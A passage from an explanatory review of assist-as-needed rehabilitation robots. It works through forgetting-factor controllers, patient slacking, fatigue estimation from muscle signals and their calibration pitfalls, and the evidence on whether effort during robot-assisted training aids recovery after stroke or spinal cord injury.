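If the robot's factor is lowered to 0.8, the forces settle where gains equal losses. At each lift, the person's force h loses 0.1 × h and gains 0.2 × shortfall, so h is twice the shortfall. The robot's force r loses 0.2 × r and gains 0.2 × shortfall, so r equals the shortfall. Because h, r and the shortfall add up to 40 N, the shortfall is 10 N, h is 20 N and r is 10 N.

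The same method gives the final forces for other robots, with the person's factor always at 0.9 (all forces in N):

| Robot's forgetting factor | Person | Robot | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 26.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 11.4 | 22.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The robot carries more than the person if its force decays more slowly than theirs, and less if it decays faster. Any help lowers the person's force below the 26.7 N they supply alone, so decay limits slacking but doesn't eliminate it. The shortfalls are large because a correction of 0.2 is weak. Pneu-WREX corrected strongly enough to keep errors under 2 cm.

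The person in the table has no weakness and could lift all 40 N, yet the robot with a factor of 0.8 still supplies 10 N. If the person could produce at most 5 N, the same robot would settle at 17.5 N. The robot gives more help to weaker people, as it did with the stroke patients, but a therapist would be wrong to take the 10 N as a measure of weakness.

A motor system might forget in this way because it saves effort. Suppose the person tries to keep down a cost made up of error and effort:

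cost = ½ × shortfall² + ½ × p × h²

The price of effort, p, says how much the person minds producing force compared with missing the target. If the person changes h by a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, with a step size of 0.2, the result is:

next h = (1 − 0.2 × p) × h + 0.2 × shortfall

This is the rule above, and a forgetting factor of 0.9 corresponds to a penalty of 0.5 on the robot's force. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a robot that never forgets has no penalty. *Context-dependent memory decay is evidence of effort minimization in motor learning* (2015) derives memory decay from a penalty of this kind. According to *Computational neurorehabilitation* (2016), experiments on how people adapt to unfamiliar forces support the idea that they minimise a weighted sum of error and effort. Forgetting may even be useful. In the simulations of *Learning with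 Slight Forgetting Optimizes Sensorimotor Transformation in Redundant Motor Systems* (2012), a network that learned without decay got stuck short of the best solution.

### Measuring how fast people relax

The person's forgetting factor of 0.9 is invented. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) uses a measured value of 0.76, the average for ten people in earlier experiments. The paper models how people adjust their muscle force from one step to the next while walking against a disturbance. Reinkensmeyer also co-wrote the Pneu-WREX papers.

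They then calculated the best robot to help such a learner. The robot had to minimise the squared error plus λ times its own squared force, where λ is the price of the robot's help. The solution is a robot with a forgetting factor of its own:

robot's factor = person's factor / (λ × K² + 1)

K is the leg's stiffness, which averaged 3.0 N per cm. The researchers set λ at 0.1 because it gave a reasonable balance of error and help in simulations. That makes the robot's factor 0.76 / 1.9 = 0.4. The exact value depends on the choice of λ, but the robot's factor is smaller than the person's for any λ above zero. On this account, a robot that helps only as needed must relax faster than the learner.

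To test this, Emken and colleagues gave ten healthy people an impairment that the researchers could switch on and off. Participants walked on a treadmill with a robot attached to the left shin. Each time the leg swung forward, the robot pushed it up with a peak force of about 6% of body weight, which made the person step too high. The researchers chose an upward push because a downward one could have caused trips. The robot could also help by cancelling part of its own push.

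Participants first walked 100 steps against the full push and learned to counter it. They then walked 100 steps without it, to undo the learning, and 200 steps with the push and the help together. On some steps, the push disappeared without warning. A person who had learned to press the leg down would then step too low, and the size of this after-effect showed how much they had learned.

With help, people's first errors were much smaller, and the help shrank as they learned. The help never reached zero, because the robot kept responding to natural variation in step height. The team then made the software ignore errors within three standard deviations of a person's usual step height, or roughly 4 cm either way. With this change, the help faded to zero in all ten people, and the after-effects were about as large as those of learning without help.

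Four of the ten also walked with the robot's factor set to 0.90, above the average human value. The robot took over, as the theory predicted, and ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. The after-effects were significantly smaller, so these people had learned less about countering the impairment. Individual differences may explain some of the wide range, because the human factor had a standard deviation of 0.21 and some people forget more slowly than a robot set to 0.90.

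The experiment supports the rule for healthy adults aged 23 to 39, who learned within tens of steps. Emken and colleagues state that their protocol is not rehabilitation, and they leave open whether months of recovery after a stroke follow the same equation. They also note that assistance slows adaptation when it introduces the full difficulty only gradually, and that where large errors are safe, exaggerating them may teach faster than reducing them.

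### Slacking behind a small error

Even with decay, a robot may respond to slacking by helping more. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, argue that any controller that sets its help from the tracking error has this fault. When the patient does less, the error grows briefly, the robot helps more and the error shrinks again, so the patient appears to be doing well if judged only by the error.

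The controller uses two settings, one for the robot's assistance and one for how strongly the patient's own push counts towards the movement. An optimiser adjusts both 100 times a second. In a first test, one healthy participant followed a circle of 12 cm radius while pushing too little, then about right, then too hard. The participant's calculated share of the driving force rose from 0.10 to 0.88 and then to 1.00.

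They then simulated slacking by feeding the same artificial force signal to three controllers and cutting the simulated person's contribution to 45% for ten seconds. A controller driven purely by error raised its help almost at once. The forgetting-factor controller modelled on Pneu-WREX let the error grow briefly before its help rose. The new controller also raised its help, but it reduced the weight it gave to the person's push as well, so its settings reflected the drop in effort. Over the whole test, the new controller put the human share at 0.28, against 0.54 for the forgetting-factor controller and 0.60 for the error-driven one.

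These shares describe how each controller divided the work. They do not measure anyone's effort, and an artificial signal cannot increase in response to a change in the robot. The experiment shows that software can make slacking visible to a therapist. It did not test whether the new controller would reduce slacking. Because that controller helps more when the person does less, a learner like the one in the table would have little reason to resume lifting.

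A human therapist may notice sooner. *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words* (2026) describes a system in which a therapist guides the patient's robot through a handle that transmits the patient's forces back. It argues that therapists who can feel those forces and know the patient's condition can be trusted not to take over. That expectation is plausible but was not measured. Wolbrecht and colleagues cite a relevant comparison in which people with spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking with a stiff robot than with human therapists, but that robot did not adapt its help.

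### Help that the patient has to power

Another way to limit slacking is to have patients power the assistance themselves. Washabaugh, Treadway and colleagues (2018) built a motorless exoskeleton that links the wearer's elbows, so that bending one arm bends the other. Someone with a weak right arm can move it with the left. They tested the device with people who had had strokes and with able-bodied people, recording elbow muscle activity with sEMG. Either the wearer's other arm or an experimenter supplied the power, and the wearer either worked with the driven arm or tried to rest it.

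The muscles of the driven arm were more active when wearers supplied the power themselves, even when the researchers told them to relax that arm, and the unintended activity lasted throughout the trial. In terms of the cost above, the help now takes effort from the wearer's other arm, which could explain why people don't leave everything to the device. That effort does not explain why an arm that is supposed to be resting works at all. The activity suggests that using one arm to drive the other activates the driven arm to some extent, whatever the person intends.

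More muscle activity during an exercise does not necessarily mean that a person can move without the device. Manczurowsky, Mayne and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating self-assistance during functional reach with a passive hydrostatic exoskeleton*, looked for signs that people come to depend on this kind of help. They linked two gloves with water and air lines so that one hand could open or close the other. Twenty healthy young adults reached for and lifted an object as fast as they could with the left hand, while electrical stimulation forced that hand to close. The stimulation initially made reaching and grasping about 50% slower.

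Ten participants could use their right hand to help their left, while ten others could not. The group with help improved faster but failed slightly more often, on about one attempt in 20. Their performance didn't decline when the researchers took the help away, and by the last block of unassisted practice, the two groups had similar speeds and success rates. So the help neither created dependence nor gave a lasting advantage. The study provides little evidence about slacking after a stroke, because these participants had full strength and their difficulty ended when the current was switched off.

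### Whether slacking is a preference

By the simplest rule for revealed preference, a patient who could lift the arm but lets the robot do it has chosen the easier option. Game theory offers a case for treating this as a real choice. *Rehabilitation as a game* (Parodi, Viola and colleagues, 2024) models the patient and the robot as two players. Each player's objective is to bring the hand to rest at the target while limiting its own effort. The paper looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own actions.

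The split of 20 N and 10 N in the table is such an equilibrium. If the robot supplies 10 N, the person's best response is (40 − 10) / 1.5 = 20 N. If the person supplies 20 N, the robot's best response is (40 − 20) / 2 = 10 N. If the robot has no penalty on its effort and fills any gap, the person's best response is to do nothing, and the equilibrium is 0 N and 40 N. Parodi and colleagues therefore call slacking the optimal behaviour of a person with a helping partner. They conclude that the robot must be "lazier" than the patient, meaning that it must penalise its own effort more heavily than the patient does. If both learn at the same speed, this is equivalent to the robot forgetting faster than the patient.

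A healthy person made 60 short reaches with a generous and a lazy version of the robot. The lazy version pushed less than the generous one, and the person's movements were more curved and irregular with it. The paper reports the robot's forces but not the person's, so it doesn't show that the person worked harder with the lazy version.

If this account is right, p resembles a preference, because it describes how much error a person will accept to save force. *Learning vs. minding* (2023) raises a similar possibility about experiments on learning, where larger errors might come from a different trade-off between error and effort and not from learning less. The force a person supplies is a poor guide to p. In the table, a person whose p never changes supplies 26.7 N alone, 20 N with one robot and nothing with another. Software that treated the last result as a wish to do nothing would be mistaking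 an effect of the robot's constant help for a preference.

Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, takes the view that patients do not choose to slack. He defines slacking as an "automatic, slow reduction in effort" when the error of movement is small, and attributes it to a procedure the brain uses to save effort. He compares it to the way people favour their better hand after a stroke, which constraint-induced movement therapy counters by putting that hand in a mitt. Pneu-WREX's force rose gradually even though patients had been told to keep moving, which fits his view. So does the muscle activity that Washabaugh and colleagues found in resting arms, which was higher than people intended.

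An automatic process can still be optimal. The learner in the table reaches the equilibrium by forgetting a tenth of a force at a time, without calculating anything. The two views predict different responses when someone points out the slacking. If patients are choosing to save effort, a reminder that the effort is good for them could change that choice for the rest of the session. If the process is automatic, their force should rise sharply after each reminder and then fall again.

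In the Pneu-WREX experiment, patients who had been relaxing were told to join in, which comes close to this test. Without the decay, the robot kept most of the load. But this result fits either view, because a robot that is already holding the hand on target leaves nothing for a willing patient to do. A better test would switch on the decay, remind patients to join in, and record their force for several minutes afterwards.

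*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026) gives motivation a larger role. In its model, too much help makes the exercise less challenging, which lowers motivation and then effort. A bored patient might respond to a harder game or to less help from the robot. The paper also cites an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more had smaller Fugl-Meyer gains, though this correlation does not show which caused the other.

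Asking patients may not show how much they contribute to a movement. Wolbrecht and colleagues report that their patients "felt in control" while training, and credit this to the robot's softness. But a soft robot lets the patient stray from the path whether it carries a tenth of the arm's weight or all of it, so a patient could feel in control while contributing very little.

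## Telling fatigue from a change of aim or effort

Pneu-WREX would respond the same way to a tired arm and a slacking one. Muscle signals can help separate the two, because a tired muscle works harder for the same torque, while a slacking one does less work and produces less torque. Li and colleagues' October 2026 controller for a wearable elbow robot uses this difference. It keeps running estimates of the wearer's capability and of the path the wearer means to follow. When the arm strays from the expected path, a value called the gate sets how much of the deviation goes into updating each estimate.

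### Capability from torque and muscle activity

Before using the robot, the wearer tenses the elbow muscles as hard as possible three times while sEMG sensors record the activity. The software expresses all later activity as a share of that maximum and compares it with the torque the wearer is contributing:

capability = wearer's torque / share of maximum muscle activity

Someone who produces 4 N m at 20% muscle activity has a capability of 4 / 0.2 = 20 N m. If they try harder and produce 10 N m at 50%, the estimate is still 20 N m because only their effort has changed. If the muscle then tires, the same 4 N m might take 29% activity, and the estimate falls to about 14 N m.

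The software estimates the capability that best fits the recent pairs of torque and activity, and it limits how far the estimate can move at each step. Hard pushes count for more than gentle ones, which makes sense because gentle ones are poor evidence of capability. An error of 0.1 N m in the calculated torque shifts the ratio of torque to activity by 0.2 N m at 50% activity, but by 3.3 N m at 3% activity. When participants in the first experiment reached with no added weight, their biceps activity averaged just under 3%.

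The robot then supplies whatever the movement needs beyond half of the wearer's capability:

help = required torque − 0.5 × capability

Help never goes below zero. For a lift that needs 12 N m, a capability of 20 N m gives 12 − 10 = 2 N m of help, and a capability of 14 N m gives 12 − 7 = 5 N m. The help doesn't depend on how much the wearer contributes. A wearer with a capability of 20 N m who supplies only 4 N m still gets 2 N m, plus a gentle spring-like pull towards the path, so slacking brings little extra help.

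Both of these wearers could do the whole lift alone, at 60% and 86% of their capability. The factor of 0.5 is therefore a judgement about how hard people should have to work. Li and colleagues used the same value for everyone. Other values would give very different help on the 12 N m lift (all figures in N m):

| Capability | Help with a factor of 0.5 | Help with 0.8 | Help with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
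| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

With a factor of 1, the robot helps only when the wearer could not finish alone, which is the strictest interpretation of assist-as-needed. The robot can estimate the wearer's capability for this calculation from muscle signals, but it cannot determine the factor from them.

### Sorting a deviation into aim or strength

The gate compares two kinds of evidence. A lasting push between arm and robot, beyond the help the robot meant to give, is evidence of a new aim. The software ignores very small pushes and lets brief ones fade. Evidence of changed capability comes from a mismatch between the torque the wearer produced and the torque their muscle activity should have produced at the last capability estimate. The two combine like this:

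gate = (aim evidence + 0.5 × c) / (aim evidence + capability evidence + c)

The small constant c keeps weak evidence from pushing the gate close to 0 or 1. Suppose c is 0.1, the aim evidence is 0.3 and the capability evidence is 0.1. The gate is then 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, so the correction to the path gets 70% of its full weight and the new data on capability gets 30%. If the two evidence values are swapped, the gate is 0.3. As both values approach zero, the gate approaches 0.5.

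The gate has no setting for slacking. When a patient eases off, torque and muscle activity fall together, so their ratio stays the same and the software detects no loss of capability. But the arm sags onto the robot, which resembles a sustained push. By these equations, the gate should shift towards inferring a new aim, and the robot would lower its path to meet the arm. In the example of the patient lifting an arm to a shelf, this controller could distinguish a tired patient from the others, but it would probably treat a patient who let the robot do the work as one who wanted a lower lift. Li and colleagues did not test this case.

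In the first experiment, nine healthy adults with an average age of 24 reached for targets at three heights, with no weight, a light weight or a heavy weight on the wrist. The software received neither the height nor the weight. It always started with the path to the middle target, so it had to detect from the wearer's behaviour when the target was higher or lower. Each person made 27 reaches with each of three controllers: the full controller, a version without the gate, and an error-based controller that kept to the middle path.

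The average tracking error was 0.017 radians (about 1 degree) with the gate, 0.041 (2.3 degrees) without it and 0.127 (7.3 degrees) with the error-based controller. Both versions that estimated aim and capability had significantly lower error than the error-based controller. The difference between the versions with and without the gate was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence for estimating aim and capability separately, but weaker evidence for the gate.

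The error figures also favour the new controllers, because they measure the distance between the arm and the controller's own path. A robot that moves its path to wherever the arm goes will score well even if it has misjudged the wearer. The position of the arm at the end of each reach is a fairer measure. Without a weight, the elbow angle differed between low and high reaches by 33 degrees with the gate, 28 degrees without it and 24 degrees with the error-based controller, which kept pulling people towards the middle. The targets were the same each time, so the gated robot seems to have restricted people's movement the least.

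The gate itself moved in the expected directions. Values above 0.5 favour a new aim and values below it favour changed capability:

| Weight on the wrist | Low target | Middle target | High target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Light | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Heavy | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

These averages are well away from 0 and 1, so the robot was always adjusting both estimates to some extent. With the heavy weight and low target, the gate leaned towards capability even though the aim had also changed.

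The experiment used weights to simulate lost strength, but no participant became weaker. Suppose that raising the bare forearm takes 4 N m and that holding a bag of sugar adds 3 N m. A wearer with a capability of 20 N m now produces 7 N m at 35% activity. The software doesn't account for the sugar, so it counts only 4 N m and calculates a capability of 4 / 0.35, or about 11 N m. Extra help is reasonable because the lift is harder, but a therapist who read the robot's log as a strength record would wrongly conclude that the wearer had lost nearly half their strength. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their estimate as the torque effectively available in the current task.

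### What the robot did when people were tired

The second experiment used real fatigue: the same nine people moved a cup to three heights, lifted weights until they were tired, and moved the cup again. The capability estimate fell from about 46 N m to about 37, and the average help rose by 0.25 to 0.30 N m, depending on the height, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.33 and p = 0.49). Tracking error did rise significantly, so people moved less accurately after the weights, but the experiment doesn't establish that the estimator followed their loss of strength.

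Li and colleagues write that the changes were in the same direction for all participants. This is hard to reconcile with the result for help, because if all nine people had received more help after the weights, this kind of test could not give a p-value above about 0.35.

The task also barely tested the help rule. Raising a forearm and a cup takes only a few newton metres, well below half the average estimate of 37 N m, so the rule gives no help at that estimate. The small rise presumably came from people or moments with far lower estimates, since estimates varied widely after the weights (a standard deviation of up to 20 N m). A patient with a capability of 5 N m would test the rule much more, but nobody like that took part.

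### A weak push on the first day

The estimate depends on those three maximum contractions. Suppose a patient with a capability of 20 N m uses only 60% of their strength in them, perhaps because of pain or because they have misunderstood the therapist. The software records that muscle activity as their maximum. Later, the patient produces 4 N m, which takes 20% of their true maximum activity. The software calculates this as 20 / 60 = 33% of the recorded maximum, which gives a capability of 12 N m. On the 12 N m lift, the patient then gets 6 N m of help instead of 2 N m.

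More data won't correct this, because every later reading uses the same wrong maximum. The software could detect the error if activity rose above 100%, but that is unlikely while the robot carries half the lift, because the patient needs to supply only 6 N m, or 30% of what they can really do. A patient who wanted an easy session could get one by holding back for a few seconds at the start.

Healthy volunteers can usually produce a convincing maximum contraction. Mugnosso, Marini and colleagues (2018), in *Muscle fatigue assessment during robot-mediated movements*, point out that the result depends on motivation and that people with little remaining movement can hardly perform the test. Li and colleagues recorded muscle activity but not torque during the maximum contractions, so even the 46 N m figure for their young participants appears to be extrapolated from gentler movements.

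### When the injury limits the drive to the muscle

A stroke damages the pathways that carry commands from the brain, so a patient may try as hard as possible and still activate only part of a muscle. By itself, this does not make the software's estimate wrong. If the muscle could produce 20 N m but the patient can activate only half of it, their maximum activity and maximum torque are both halved. The software correctly estimates 10 N m, because capability means the torque the patient can produce voluntarily.

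A patient with impaired neural drive to a muscle can produce a record that looks the same as that of a patient with healthy drive who made half an effort. One test stimulates the muscle electrically during an attempted maximum contraction. If the force rises, the muscle had force in reserve, but the test does not show whether the patient was unable to use it or did not try.

A larger problem is *central fatigue*, a loss of drive, unlike *peripheral fatigue*, a loss within the muscle. Peripheral fatigue lowers the ratio of torque to activity, because the muscle produces less torque for the same activity. With central fatigue, the patient can no longer reach the same activity, but each unit of activity still produces the same torque. A gentle movement therefore gives the same ratio as before, and the estimate does not change.

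The table applies this to the 12 N m lift, using readings from a movement in which the patient produces 4 N m (capability and help in N m):

| Situation | True capability | Activity reading | Estimated capability | Help given | Help with the true capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 20 | 20% | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Tired muscle | 14 | 29% | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| Tired drive | 14 | 20% | 20 | 2 | 5 |
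| Rested, but gave 60% in calibration | 20 | 33% | 12 | 6 | 2 |

A patient whose fatigue weakens the nervous system's drive to the muscle (central fatigue) needs the most extra help and gets none. This may be common after a stroke. In *Motor Unit Activity during Fatiguing Isometric Muscle Contraction in Hemispheric Stroke Survivors*, McManus, Hu and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to press sideways with the index finger at 30% of their maximum force until they could no longer hold it, once with each hand. Afterwards, the nerve cells driving the muscle fired 13.5% more slowly on the side affected by the stroke, with almost no average change on the other side. They concluded that central fatigue dominated on the affected side. The two hands worked at different absolute forces, but in the five people whose hands were similarly strong, firing still slowed faster on the affected side.

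Healthy people also lose drive to their muscles. In *Mechanisms for the age‐related increase in fatigability of the elbow flexor muscles*, 60 young and older adults exercised the muscles that bend the elbow, and their ability to activate them fell by a similar amount in both age groups. Those who lost more power tended to lose more activation, but the correlation was weak (−0.33). The weight-lifting in Li and colleagues' experiment may have produced some central fatigue that their estimator could not detect.

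### Three other signs of fatigue

The most common alternative measure also comes from sEMG. As a muscle tires, electrical pulses travel more slowly along its fibres, so each pulse lasts longer at the electrode and the signal shifts towards lower frequencies. Researchers usually track this shift using the median frequency, which splits the signal's power in half. The median frequency can be measured without a maximum contraction, and it can change before performance does. Signal strength is harder to interpret because a stronger signal can mean fatigue or just that more of the muscle is working, as *Investigation of Fatigability during Repetitive Robot-Mediated Arm Training* notes in a study of people with multiple sclerosis.

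The frequency shift mainly reflects changes in the muscle, so it understates fatigue in people whose neural drive to the muscle fails first. In the finger experiment, maximum force fell on both sides, but during the long press the median frequency fell by 44% on the less affected side and 16% on the affected side. A robot that compared the two hands by frequency would rate the affected hand as less tired.

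Performance can also improve while muscle signals suggest fatigue. In the pilot study *Temporal Changes in Electromyographic Activity and Gait Ability during Extended Walking*, stroke survivors walked for about 20 minutes. They were walking faster at the end than at the start, although the frequency of the muscle signal had fallen in one thigh muscle on the affected side and one shin muscle on the other. They may have been warming up or getting used to the task while some muscles tired.

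Self-reports measure perceived fatigue, which agrees even less with the other signs. Rahamatali, De Bont and colleagues (2020), in *Post-stroke fatigue*, studied 62 people at least six months after a stroke. On a questionnaire about everyday fatigue, 71% had scores that count as a problem, but only 23% slowed by at least a tenth between the first and last minutes of a six-minute walk. The questionnaire scores did not correlate with slowing or with loss of force while pushing against a machine for 45 seconds, but they did correlate with depression (0.63), anxiety (0.53) and poor sleep (0.51).

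Despite this, a patient's answer could still be useful to a robot. The questionnaire asked about daily life rather than the present moment, the participants had mild impairments, and the pushing test used only the unaffected leg. In *Reliability, Responsiveness, and Validity of the Visual Analog Fatigue Scale*, Tseng, Gajewski and Kluding (2010) developed a scale for the tiredness that follows exertion and used it with 21 people before and after exercise. Their scale is closer to what a robot would need to ask.

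Tiredness doesn't always come with worse performance. In *Exploring the relationship between effort perception and poststroke fatigue* (De Doncker, Charles and colleagues, 2020), 58 people with mild impairments after a stroke squeezed a handgrip to a target force. Those who reported more fatigue in daily life held the force for longer. Perceived effort, measured indirectly, explained 11.6% of the variation in their fatigue. A robot that treated a report of fatigue as a loss of strength would have given extra help to some of the people who held the force longest.

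Asking patients to rate their effort during exercise also has practical problems. *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy* (2025) describes a robot that talks patients through exercises and adjusts the difficulty according to how hard they say they are working. Its developers found the answers too subjective to use as the only measure of difficulty. The software also had trouble turning open-ended replies into scores, and because it had no information about patients' state before a session, it often overexerted those who were already tired. *Multimuscule Surface-EMG Characterization of Upper-Limb Fatigue During Repetitive Haptic Interaction* (August 2026) adds that ratings depend on people's expectations and on when they are asked.

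### More help, an easier task, a rest or no change

Even a correct reading of fatigue leaves open what the robot should do about it. Take the patient whose capability has fallen from 20 N m to 14 during a session of 12 N m lifts, with the robot supplying 2 N m. The table shows the options (torques in N m):

| Response | Lift needs | Robot supplies | Patient supplies | Share of patient's capability |
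|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 2 | 10 | 71% |
| More help | 12 | 5 | 7 | 50% |
| Easier lift | 9 | 2 | 7 | 50% |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Giving more help puts the same load on the muscle as setting an easier lift, but the patient practises a different movement. With more help, they still make the full reach while the robot does more of the work, whereas with an easier lift they make a shorter reach and do most of the work themselves.

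Li and colleagues' controller only ever adds help, and the extreme form of this is taking over the task. *Adaptive robot mediated upper limb training using electromyogram-based muscle fatigue indicators* describes an earlier robot that learned a shared job from its human partner and took over once the person's fatigue passed a threshold. That suits a worker with a long shift ahead, and the robot's designers did not intend it for therapy.

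Fatigue can also degrade the signal a robot uses to detect the patient's intentions, in which case the robot needs to change how it detects them as well as how it helps. *A hybrid EMG–EEG interface for robust intention detection and fatigue-adaptive control* (2025) combined muscle signals with brain signals recorded through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and adjusted the weight given to each as the muscles tired. During high fatigue, this method identified the intended movement 91.4% of the time, compared with 83.1% for muscle signals alone.

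Electrically stimulating the muscle could also make up for some of the missing drive. *AI-driven hybrid rehabilitation* (2025) describes a robot that adjusts this stimulation when software classifies the muscle as fatigued. Range of movement and torque improved in the three men who tried it after a stroke, but such a small trial cannot show how much the fatigue adjustment contributed.

Making the task easier requires knowing what makes it hard for the particular patient. Earlier software usually adjusted a single feature, such as the distance of a reach. *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees* (2025) fits a separate measure of difficulty for each person, using data from 15 stroke patients who did reaching exercises with a robot arm. These measures would still need updating as the person tired.

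A second controller from Li and colleagues' laboratory, described in *A Flow-Theoretic Multimodal Control Framework Fusing Mental and Physical Engagement* (Leng, Li and colleagues, 2026), chooses among several responses using attention estimated from EEG and physical effort estimated from sEMG. If the wearer is attentive but the muscles do little, the controller treats this as inability and the robot helps. If the muscles are working but attention drifts, the robot holds the arm more stiffly to the path. It pauses the exercise if both are low and keeps it challenging if both are high. In tests with healthy participants, the robot used 71.9% less energy than with a controller based on sEMG alone, and the share of time in which both attention and effort were high rose from 4.6% to 42.8%.

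The second result partly follows from the design, since the controller steers people toward the state being measured. The diagnosis is also uncertain where it matters most for a tired patient, because a person can concentrate on the screen and still leave the lifting to the robot. The controller would classify that as inability and help more. It could also classify growing skill as boredom, since a well-practised movement needs little attention. Its threshold for low effort is 30% of the maximum contraction, so it also has the calibration problem.

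Rest seems the safest response, but the robot has to determine when to end it. After ten minutes of rest in McManus and colleagues' experiment, the electrical pulses in the muscle had returned to their normal length, but maximum force was still below its starting level on both sides. Software that used the muscle signal's frequency to measure recovery could restart the exercise too early.

### Practising while tired

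One reason to change something when a person tires is that practising while tired can slow learning. In *Fatigue induces long-lasting detrimental changes in motor-skill learning*, Branscheidt, Kassavetis and colleagues (2019) taught 38 healthy people to pinch a sensor with a sequence of precise forces. Before practising on the first day, one group squeezed until their maximum force had dropped by about 60%. Nobody was tired on the second day, but that group still learned more slowly and ended the day below the level the others had reached on the first. A subgroup that kept practising took until the end of the third day to catch up.

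The tired group still had enough strength for the task. Their mistakes came mostly from pressing too hard, so a robot that added force would not have addressed the main problem. The deficit also appeared in the other hand, which had neither tired nor practised. When the researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the brain's motor cortex straight after people had practised while tired, those people learned at close to the normal rate the next day. This suggests that practising while tired had left an unhelpful memory, which the pulses partly erased.

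The effect of fatigue on learning depends on the skill. Branscheidt and colleagues found no harm from fatigue when people learned a sequence of key presses, which needs little control of force. A 2026 study of healthy adults, *Expert Motor Synergies Emerge Predominantly Offline During Early Skill Learning*, also found no detectable effect of fatigue on early learning of key presses, though its participants got tired only from the practice. A patient relearning how to hold a paper cup without crushing it may therefore have more reason to stop when tired than one relearning the order of steps in making tea.

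None of these learners had had a stroke, and the closest evidence comes from rats. *Post-stroke rehabilitative mechanisms in individualized fatigue level–controlled treadmill training in rats* compared forced running with running that the researchers kept below each animal's fatigue threshold, using muscle signals, in two groups of 13 rats from day 2 to day 14 after a brain haemorrhage. The fatigue-controlled rats had less central fatigue and recovered more drive from the injured side of the brain, while forced training over-strengthened the uninjured side. Two weeks of treadmill running in rats is very different from arm therapy in people, but the result is relevant to central fatigue, which McManus and colleagues found to dominate after a stroke and which Li and colleagues' estimator would be most likely to miss.

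Stopping early also reduces practice, and many therapists want patients to practice more. In *Neurotechnology-Based, Intensive, Supplementary Upper-Extremity Training for Inpatients With Subacute Stroke* (2025), patients in the early weeks after a stroke took well to intensive extra arm training. The researchers warned that fatigue could limit how much training patients keep up as the dose rises. They had not measured fatigue and recommended that later studies do so.

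## Whether effort during robot training improves recovery

The case for withholding help assumes that patients make less effort when a robot helps them, and that patients who make less effort recover less. Wolbrecht and colleagues designed Pneu-WREX's fading force around both claims, but they presented the link between effort and recovery as a premise that readers could accept or reject. Researchers have measured the drop in effort directly. The effect of reduced effort on recovery is harder to isolate, because a robot that changes how hard patients work usually also changes how many movements they make, how often they succeed and how much they enjoy the session.

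### Energy use in a stiff robot

The 60% saving in energy that Wolbrecht and colleagues cite comes from a treadmill study by Israel and colleagues (2006). The 12 participants had incomplete spinal cord injuries and some ability to walk. They stepped both in a motorised frame that moved their legs along a fixed path and with therapists who helped by hand as needed. When the researchers asked them to follow the frame's movement, they used much less energy than with the therapists, and the muscles that swing the leg forward were less active. When the researchers asked for maximum effort in the frame, the difference shrank.

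The stiff robot let participants make less effort but didn't force them to, and a simple instruction restored part of the lost effort. But participants also used less energy in the frame when they were only standing, because it held them steady and left them no balancing to do, however hard they tried.

*Rethinking the tools in the toolbox* (2022), a commentary on robot-assisted walking, makes a similar point about the Lokomat, a treadmill robot with motorised leg braces. The Lokomat mainly helps to swing the leg forward, which accounts for only about 10% of the energy used in walking. Pushing off, supporting the body on one leg and keeping balance take much more, and the robot either gives no adaptive help with these or restricts them. If the 10% figure roughly holds for people with spinal cord injuries, help with swinging the leg could not explain a 60% reduction in energy use, even if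 the robot did all of the swinging.

Making the robot softer does not necessarily restore the effort. *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI* (Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener, 2010) compared four kinds of control as 11 people with incomplete spinal cord injuries walked in the Lokomat during a single session. With soft control but fixed timing, people's steps varied more and the forces between leg and robot fell, but their heart rate and muscle activity were not significantly higher than with stiff control. They took part more actively when they could also choose the timing of their steps. The study measured only immediate effects, so it doesn't show whether the extra activity led to better walking.

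### Reasons to expect harm or benefit from help

The *guidance hypothesis* from motor learning research gives one reason to expect robotic assistance to be harmful. According to this hypothesis, help or constant feedback improves performance while it lasts, but learners come to rely on it and do not learn to detect and correct their own errors. When the help stops, they do worse than people who practised without it. The results of people who trained with a stiff spring in Ivanova and colleagues' tracking experiment fit this pattern.

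Those participants could do the task alone. Many stroke patients cannot, so practising without help may mean failing repeatedly or not moving at all. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, describe several ways help might aid such patients, such as allowing more repetitions and making a discouraging exercise manageable. In one study they cite, patients reported more motivation with physical help than with no help or help that only changed the picture on the screen.

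Help may also improve the signals the brain receives, because when a robot completes a movement the patient is trying to make, the patient feels the movement during the attempt. Repeating this might strengthen the brain's connections between attempt and sensation. This is a reason for robots to help when the patient tries, but not to move the arm regardless of effort.

The argument from repetition depends on whether effort is counted per movement or per session. In one trial that Choudhuri and colleagues reviewed, patients made about 1,050 finger movements in a two-hour session, or 525 an hour. *Robot-Assisted Therapy in Upper Extremity Hemiparesis* (2019) mentions an arm trial in which robot training had no advantage over usual care, but the robot group was limited to 60 attempts an hour to match usual care. Suppose a patient who gets help puts only half as much effort into each movement.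 At 525 movements an hour, the total effort would still equal that of about 260 full-effort movements, more than four times as many as 60. The comparison is crude because finger movements are easier than arm movements, but it shows that help can lower the effort per movement while raising the effort per session.

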